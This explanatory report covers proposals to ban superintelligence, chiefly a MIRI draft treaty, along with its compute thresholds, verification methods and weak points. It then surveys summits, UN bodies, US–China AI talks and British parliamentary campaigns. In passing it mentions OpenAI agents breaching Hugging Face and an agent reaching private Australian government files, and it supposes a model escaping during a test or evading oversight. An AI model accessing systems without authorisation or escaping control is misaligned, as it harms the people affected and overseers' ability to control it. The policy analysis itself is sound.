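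| Conditional treaty | Development that auditors find too risky | An amount of training compute | A network of AI safety institutes | An order to pause | Incentives to join |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, for at least 20 years | Compute limits, with approval before training | Licensing bodies and inspectors | Loss of licence, chips switched off | Coordination, not imposition |
| MIRI draft | Superintelligence, large training runs and some research | 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Loss of hardware, sanctions, force | No AI chips, and the same threat of force |

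### The strictest draft, article by article

Scher and colleagues wrote out a full treaty text, which makes their proposal easier to test than most. Its fifteen articles provide as follows.

1. Members do not develop or deploy superintelligence, and they prevent anyone in their territory from doing so.
2. Superintelligence means AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Three limits on training, at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, do most of the practical work. A *covered cluster* is any linked set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
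3. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, and its Director-General can change the limits for 30 days in an emergency.
4. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Above 10²², a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size, and may start only with written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The technical body can pause a run, and can make exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.
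5. Within 120 days, members put all covered clusters into declared facilities and register their chips. They report any later move at least 14 days ahead.
6. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Where they cannot do so, production stops. Members normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders.
7. Inspectors continuously check what declared clusters compute. If they cannot tell, the operator must switch the chips off.
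8. Members restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Research on narrow applications remains legal.
9. Each member has an agency that penalises forbidden research. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.
10. Members share intelligence and protect whistleblowers. When the council orders a surprise inspection, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. A country has to accept at most 20 of these a year.
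11. A member accused of a violation has five days to explain itself. If the council finds against it, it can demand that the member give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.
12. Any member may act against a project that is heading for superintelligence, inside or outside the coalition. Sanctions normally come first, followed by sabotage, seizure of chips or a military strike. Other members promise not to retaliate.
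13. The technical body tests new models to see whether the limits are still low enough.
14. The council can amend the treaty by consensus, and holds a review conference every three years.
15. The treaty has no end date. A member can leave after 12 months' notice, but must first hand over or disable its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and they chose low ones because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A company therefore could not repeat even GPT-4's training run, but people could keep using existing models.

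The draft is weakest against the two states that matter most, the United States and China, because the council decides by consensus and each can veto an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it broke the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues took the idea of surprise inspections, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it. If Washington and Beijing disagreed, each would have to fall back on Article XII and threaten the other with sanctions, sabotage or attack. That is close to the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues expect without an agreement, but with clearer rules about what would provoke a strike.

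### How the draft would class a training run

The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the number of seconds. An H100 in realistic use performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose a company trains a language model on 1,000 H100s for five days, or 432,000 seconds. The run uses 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 432,000, or about 4.3 × 10²³ operations.

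The cluster has more than 16 chips, so it must be in a declared facility. The run is between 10²² and 10²⁴, so it is legal with prior approval, and inspectors can ask for copies of the model as it develops. If the company kept going for 12 days, the run would pass 10²⁴ and become illegal.

If the company instead starts with a model that anyone can download, the limit for further training is 10²³ operations. The cluster reaches that limit after about 28 hours, so the same five-day run would be illegal. A student who trains a small model on eight H100s for ten days uses about 7 × 10²¹ operations and needs no permission.

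The same arithmetic shows how quickly a hidden cluster could break the rules. The last two columns give Scher and colleagues' estimates of how useful satellites would be and how soon authorities could register clusters of each size.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Satellites | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Very useful | Day 1 |
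| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | No use | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | No use | Year 2 |

The treaty's deadline conflicts with this timetable. Article V gives members 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but Scher and colleagues expect the smallest clusters to take up to two years. An honest government could therefore miss the deadline and violate the treaty, and its rivals could not easily tell it from a dishonest one.

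### How inspectors would check

Verification begins with counting chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and only three (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory those chips need. Inspectors would therefore have a manageable number of factories to watch, though they would also have to cover China's growing chip industry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting the chips in a data centre by their unique identifiers as highly feasible within a year.

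Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and smaller companies and unknown owners hold 3.4 million. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Sales records would help domestic authorities find many of these chips, but smugglers and secret state projects have strong reasons to keep theirs out of the records.

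In the second step, states would declare their data centres, and inspectors would compare each declaration with the chips in the building. They would then guard the entrances so that nobody could remove any chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this highly feasible within two years, since existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. Satellites and electricity records help to find large undeclared sites. One H100 chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much as a small city. Some factories use that much too, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that it isn't a disguised data centre.

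Next, inspectors must find out what a declared cluster is doing. It might be running an existing model for customers, which the draft permits, or training a new one, which it may not. Several methods could tell them apart:

- With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables would allow one and prevent the other.
- Meters outside the chips can record power use and network traffic, which differ between kinds of work.
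- An operator can declare what its chips computed, and inspectors can repeat some of the work to see whether the results match.
- Security features inside the chips could report their use or disable them from a distance.

The last of these would make inspections far less intrusive, but it is the least ready. Scher and colleagues expect features that could withstand a capable state to take two to five years to develop, and another one to two years to fit to existing chips. Until then, inspectors would need permanent physical access to the machines. Koopmanschap and Barten still believe that controlling declared sites is a technically solvable problem, because inspectors who remain unsure can have the power cut. Their analysis leaves out the commercial and political consequences, which would be serious because a shutdown would also stop every legal service running on the same chips.

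Inspectors cannot count chips at undeclared sites, so the remaining steps depend on spies and informants. The draft forbids members to obstruct one another's satellites and other surveillance, and it requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing. Governments already have intelligence services, but they would have to share some of their findings without revealing how they got them.

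Whistleblowers could reveal a secret project even at a site that satellites would miss. The draft cancels any employment contract clause that would silence them and obliges members to offer them and their families asylum. A large data centre needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, and any of them might report it, particularly if they believed the project could kill everyone. These protections need legislation but no new technology. It is uncertain whether they would persuade someone inside a Chinese or American military laboratory to speak, and technical advances will not settle that.

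### Where the checks could fail

Inspectors could not apply Article II's definition of superintelligence, because the only conclusive test of whether an AI could destroy humanity is too dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They therefore limit compute instead, and presume that any unauthorised training run above the limits aims at superintelligence. Inspectors can measure compute, but the limits would ban many harmless models and might permit a dangerous one. Any law that prohibits superintelligence, including the Sanders–Casar bill in the United States, needs a similar measurable substitute.

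**More efficient algorithms** would steadily undermine any limit governments set on training compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 H100s could train it in a week. Some advances are sudden. The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have brought about two years' worth of progress at once. For this reason the draft restricts research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, so interviews and employment checks could cover a good share of them, though a few people with ordinary computers and a new idea could still go unnoticed.

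Research done by AI may now be the hardest kind to monitor. The draft lets existing models run because in August 2025 they did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. If Amodei is right that this had changed by the summer of 2026, inspectors would have to examine what people ask existing models to do. Scher and colleagues call this more invasive and do not know how to do it reliably.

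Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to fail first at finding secret data centres. Satellites reliably find those that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s could break the draft's highest limit in 28 hours, yet it would hold only about one in 2,000 of the world's frontier AI chips, far fewer than the number whose owners are unknown. One illegal training run would not necessarily be dangerous, since the limit leaves a margin of safety. A run a hundred times larger would take the same site about four months, giving informants more time to report it. The danger should also shrink if inspectors track all new chips, because hidden ones wear out within a few years and their owners could not replace them. The first years would therefore be the riskiest, and trust between the parties is also likely to be lowest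 then.

A treaty also cannot recall an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the file that contains it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each, and had released many of them openly. The draft is meant only to stop major changes to these models, on the assumption that people will continue to run them. Even that is difficult, because someone with 16 H100 chips, which would not be monitored under the draft, could exceed the limit for further training in about ten weeks. A treaty would therefore be weaker if developers released more capable open-weight models before it took effect.

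### The power of an inspectorate

An organisation that could enforce all this would have extraordinary authority. It would approve the methods that developers use in larger training runs and decide what AI research may be conducted, taught or published. The two states on the council could amend the treaty without any other member's consent, and a member that objected would have to give up its AI hardware to leave. A country that never joined could still face a military strike, although a treaty normally cannot take away the rights of states that have not accepted it. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the Charter's wording is "if an armed attack occurs", and few lawyers would call a training run an armed attack.

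Domestic law would also be an obstacle. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing better training methods would raise the same question for a much larger group of people.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the monitoring, and propose narrow powers, transparency and international oversight to prevent this. Their main reply is that a race would concentrate power even more, since superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This is a serious reason to prefer a treaty to an unrestrained race, but a less persuasive reason to prefer their treaty to a conditional one, which would need far fewer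 controls on research.

### How far the comparison with nuclear inspection holds

Scher and colleagues take much of their draft from nuclear treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with inspectors, over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. A similar system for AI would be easier to run because there are few chip suppliers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft, Scher (2025) compared decommissioning a data centre with decommissioning nuclear weapons under the START treaties between Washington and Moscow. Under START I, these bitter rivals inspected each other's sites hundreds of times in the first few years. START I is a better precedent than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections of states without nuclear weapons but not of the five states it allows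 to keep them.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker on what inspectors look for. The computing power needed to train a given model falls to a third every year, but the plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, whereas the chips that could train a forbidden model also run ordinary services for millions of people, and Scher acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. Inspectors can find traces of nuclear material with a cotton swab, while a finished training run may leave only a file. That file can be copied at almost no cost, but every additional bomb requires more plutonium or uranium.

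Nuclear control has also kept working despite failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and did the same, yet the treaty still limits how many states have them. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could end humanity, so by their reasoning the inspectors they propose must never miss one, a standard no arms control system has had to meet.

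A more modest nuclear precedent, the 1963 test ban, may be more useful. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because they could not reliably detect underground tests. An AI treaty on the same principle would begin with clusters of more than 10,000 chips, which governments can find now, and add smaller ones as detection improved. It would leave real gaps, but each side could be reasonably confident that the other was complying.

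## What have governments agreed with one another so far?

Governments have not agreed to any of the limits in these drafts, even for the largest clusters. Since 2023 they have issued four summit declarations, negotiated a treaty on AI and human rights, created two United Nations bodies and linked their testing institutes. In September 2026 the United States and China also promised to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Nearly all of these commitments are voluntary, and the treaty is not mainly about loss of control.

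### The four summits

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister and keen for Britain to lead on AI safety, brought governments together at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that substantial risks might come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase refers to misalignment. The signatories promised to study these risks together but left each country to write its own policies.

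The summit led an international group of experts to begin the review that became the International AI Safety Report. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies that states should help to test new models before release. The companies took part voluntarily, and no government gained the power to block a model.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to a rule. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below it. But each company sets its own threshold, and the commitments contain no penalty for exceeding it. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again without China, signed a separate statement that named some dangerous abilities a model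 might have, such as evading human oversight or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready for the next summit.

That summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. The co-chairs, France and India, gave more attention to jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. About 60 governments and organisations, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

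The United States and China both supported the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. It called for secure and trustworthy AI, but its main projects were voluntary schemes to widen access to AI, teach skills and share tools. It had roughly three times as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration, though warnings of catastrophe had largely disappeared from the texts by then.

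### The treaty on human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, negotiated the first international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the EU and the United States under President Biden signed on the first day. A state that signs is not bound by the treaty until it ratifies it.

States that ratify the convention must assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people a remedy when its use violates their rights. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention does not cover national defence, and it lets states exempt work that protects their national security. It also lets each state choose whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies directly or deal with them in some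 other way.

The convention's exception for research matters most for loss of control. It excludes systems still in development, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state could therefore apply the convention to a test like the one behind the Hugging Face breach only by arguing that the test could interfere with one of these.

The 27 members of the EU have gone further and agreed on a binding law, the AI Act, though it covers only the European market. Developers who sell the most capable models in the EU must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among these risks. The Act's preamble also repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control".

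### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the testing network

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio is one of its co-chairs. It summarises the evidence on non-military AI, and the Assembly told it not to prescribe policy. When the Assembly voted on the members in February 2026, 117 countries approved them and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

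The Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Every UN member can take part, including countries that build no frontier models but could be harmed by one. The founding resolution calls for the co-chairs to summarize the meeting rather than for governments to negotiate rules, so governments that attend take on no new obligations. The next meeting is scheduled for New York in 2027.

The network of testing institutes does narrower, more technical work. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, and Britain has led it since December 2025. China did not join. The institutes have tested the same models together, including AI agents, to see how differences in language and method change the results. Any agreement that depends on testing would need this kind of work, because countries that measure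 danger differently cannot apply the same threshold. But the network cannot order a company to hand over a model or keep it off the market.

### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic took their warning to the UN Security Council, which can impose obligations on every UN member. France convened the session. Its first meeting on the dangers of AI had been in 2023. China warned then against letting AI turn into a "runaway horse", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

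Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, reported. He asked for international cooperation and said that accountable governments, not laboratories in San Francisco, should shape the most important decisions. Amodei was more specific. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) listed four requests:

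- agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons;
- common standards for testing models;
- better ways to evaluate models and verify what they can do;
- an international system for reporting serious safety incidents.

These requests would not by themselves slow anyone down, although Amodei had called for a slower pace 11 days earlier. He promised the Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Bengio, who also spoke, objected to the companies portraying themselves as trapped in a race. He said the race was "not a law of nature" but the result of choices the companies had made.

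Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. His account gave the Council a reason to doubt simple divisions between countries. On the same day, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached private files, as The Indian Express reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

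The permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution, disagreed about what to do. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the company heads: "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He wanted a single set of global standards and said that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, called for an international framework to regulate the technology. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, but did not propose a particular rule. Hürriyet's summary of the replies left out Russia, the fifth permanent member.

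The United States opposed any new global authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". He wanted the UN to help countries build their own expertise by sharing good practice, saying, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Because the United States can veto any Council resolution, the Council could not have granted Amodei's requests in binding form.

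### The United States and China

The United States and China have been more willing to talk to each other than to accept rules from the UN. Their first official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went poorly. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Later that year, Xi Jinping and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little else followed, and the two governments held no further official talks on AI safety for two years.

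Trump and Xi ended this freeze in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to start a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that he said the talks were meant to produce a "protocol", especially to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. That concern is narrower than loss of control, and two rivals can share it without limiting their own work.

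The first round took place in September, as part of trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry confirmed it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade negotiations, led the round, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. This gives the dialogue senior leaders but also ties AI safety to disputes over tariffs and chips. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that chip exports be discussed in separate meetings.

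On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced two commitments: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel to help calm serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House statement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents justified its use or what each side must tell the other.

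#### Two names for one dialogue

The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It said both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" for the technologies concerned. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), described a "dialogue on artificial intelligence" and did not mention superintelligence. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

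The American name is not evidence that the two governments have agreed to discuss systems beyond human control, let alone to prohibit them. Trump considers "artificial intelligence" a poor name and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not just for the future systems that researchers warn about.

#### What would set off an alert?

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain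 Unclear* (2026).

Specialists have suggested what might trigger use of the planned US-China channel for AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an obvious trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command.

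The Hugging Face breach could have called for an alert under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's, because the damage was small. The breach shows why Triolo thinks each country first needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. OpenAI was slow to recognise the attack by its own agents, and a government can't warn others about an incident it hasn't been told about. A channel between two countries would also not have helped Australia.

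#### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account mentioned neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Bessent later said that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so neither government can easily hold the other to it.

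The presidents had the promised exchange in Shenzhen, if a conversation between them counts. 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had set a separate working round between officials for 27 November, but there is no confirmation that it took place.

The United States and China continued to compete throughout. Days before the summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House security official, said that September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

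### What China says it wants

Chinese leaders have explicitly accepted the principle of human control. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries must "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the September visit that AI could not develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States, according to ABC Color's *Canciller chino ve en la visita de Xi a Washington* (2026). In his official account, in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Wang added that the leaders had agreed to make good use of their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

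In the same account, Wang also indicated what China wants in return, saying that the two countries should combine their strengths "rather than guard against each other". In practice, this is an argument against American export controls. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, likewise called for both human control of AI and an equal right for every country to develop it, and opposed exclusive groups of states. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

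None of these statements includes an offer to limit the training of frontier models or to admit foreign inspectors. "Human control" could mean that developers must be able to shut a system down, that officers must approve an attack, or only that the state must supervise the technology. A Chinese negotiator could accept or reject a treaty on superintelligence without contradicting anything Xi has said. Western governments could still test the public position by asking Beijing which abilities it would consider to be outside human control and how it would check for them.

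### Which commitments bind

| Agreement | Who takes part | Does it bind? | Does it address loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No | Yes, as a risk to study |
| Seoul company promises, 2024 | 16 companies at first | No | Yes, with thresholds that companies choose |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes, with thresholds left for later |
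| Paris and New Delhi declarations, 2025 and 2026 | About 60, then nearly 90 signatories | No | Hardly |
| Council of Europe convention | States inside and outside Europe | Yes, for those that ratify | Not specifically |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU states | Yes | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members | No | As a subject for study and debate |
| Network of testing institutes | Ten founding members, without China | No | Through research and joint tests |
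| US–China dialogue and channel | Two states | No known legal duty | Possibly, depending on what triggers an alert |

### Why the declarations have not become rules

The United States and China could both agree to the Bletchley Declaration because it required so little of them. It set no deadline for a treaty and gave no organisation the task of drafting one. The host of each later summit chose its own subjects, so the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul could drop off the agenda in Paris without anyone formally rejecting them. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would probably have the same weakness, since compacts are normally political promises.

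The change of government in Washington did more damage. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe convention and helped to found the testing network, but the Trump administration rejects global regulation on principle. Rules without the United States would leave out many of the leading developers. Other governments have also been obstacles. Britain refused to sign in Paris too, and the governments that did sign there did not agree on binding limits without the Americans.

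The United States and China also lack the institutions to carry out a stricter agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American process for evaluating models as voluntary and incomplete, and finds that no single Chinese body has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier AI. It expects at least a year or two of work on layered arrangements rather than a single arms control treaty.

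Defenders of the slow approach think this is the right order. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. According to Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University, said the talks rest on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust. On this view, officials first need to know whom to call, and scientists need to agree on what counts as a dangerous result. McGuire, despite his doubts about a larger agreement, also thinks talks can help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

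The ozone treaties support this argument. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than research and information exchange, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. But the climate convention of 1992 began in a similar way and led only to the much weaker Kyoto Protocol, so shared science can prepare the way for rules without making governments want them.

For AI, the scientific part of the plan has gone fairly well. Governments have an international report, a UN panel and a network that compares tests, none of which existed before Bletchley. Political contacts have been much less steady, and the only two powers that could start or stop a race went two years without any. The defenders' case is therefore strongest for the US–China dialogue, which has barely begun, and weakest for the summits, which have moved away from the danger that brought governments to Bletchley.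 An early test is whether Washington and Beijing can agree on which incidents they must report to each other, since that wouldn't require either country to limit what it builds.

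## How have British MPs and peers responded?

A group of British legislators began to ask for binding law on AI while governments were exchanging voluntary promises. About 120 elected members and peers have signed a statement by ControlAI, the campaign group behind *A Narrow Path*. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers backed a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. Two parliamentary committees called for AI legislation that autumn, but they want a regulator rather than a ban on superintelligence. None of these efforts had produced a law by early December.

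### The statement and its signers

ControlAI began briefing British lawmakers about extinction risk in November 2024. ControlAI reports that it has since briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office. It asks them to put their names to a short text, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which makes three claims:

- Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority.
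- Specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, helps growth and public services, but superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security.
- Britain can have the benefits and limit the risks if it keeps its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems by law.

The promise mentioned in the statement comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto, which pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Labour won that election but had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025. The statement doesn't call for a treaty or a ban, so a Labour MP could sign it while asking the government only to keep its manifesto promise.

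City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported in December 2025 that the campaign had more than 100 supporters, led by Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Goldsmith, a former environment minister. ControlAI's May 2026 list has 120 names, including Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI under Rishi Sunak, and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. The campaign has support across party lines, including from John McDonnell, on the left of the Labour Party, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne.

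ControlAI describes all 120 as parliamentarians, but 32 of them sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures and have no vote at Westminster. The rest are 44 peers and 44 MPs, and the MPs make up about one in fifteen members of the House of Commons. That many MPs can secure debates and propose amendments, but they are far too few to pass anything against the government's wishes.

Some signers want to go further than the statement. City AM reported that Camrose called for binding global rules with "tripwires" that would require developers to test very powerful models and equip them with off switches. The LabourList article proposed that Parliament make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, as the regulator. People who signed ControlAI's statement do not necessarily support either idea.

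### Regulating the use of AI or its development

The campaigners' supporters in Parliament raised the subject in three debates in under two months. The debates could not change the law, but a minister had to reply on the record in each one.

The first debate, on 10 December 2025, took place in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss topics without voting on them. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP who had help from the campaign group PauseAI, opened it by listing "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world", according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament. He asked for an AI bill with support from all parties and perhaps a select committee on AI.

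Much of the debate was about harm that AI already does. MPs talked about fraud, sexual deepfakes, and chatbots that give dangerous advice to people with eating disorders. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP on ControlAI's list, worried that the armed forces were adopting models nobody fully understands, but spent most of her three minutes on bias against women. All of this is "AI safety" in ordinary speech, though a law against deepfakes would do nothing about loss of control. An MP who calls for AI regulation may be thinking only of the harm AI already does.

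Kanishka Narayan, the minister, replied that the government wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI at the point of use. This means, for example, that the health regulator deals with AI in medicine and the financial regulator with AI in banking. He would not say whether a bill was coming.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had signed ControlAI's statement, challenged the same policy in the Lords on 8 January 2026, asking whether it gave the developers of general-purpose AI a "free pass" (Hansard, 2026). Lord Leong answered for the government that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that ministers were still working out which to regulate. He personally doubted that one bill could cover everything. Clement-Jones explained his reasoning three weeks later. Once a system is more intelligent than its regulator, he argued, it is too late to regulate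 how people use it.

I think he is right about this, because a rule about use cannot stop a model from escaping during a test. Leong's reply is a fair objection to a single law for all AI, but ControlAI's statement was a call for a law on only the most powerful systems.

### Three requests from Lord Fairfax

The January debate began with a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer who thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, went well beyond the statement he had signed. He asked the government to publicly recognise that superintelligence could cause human extinction, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

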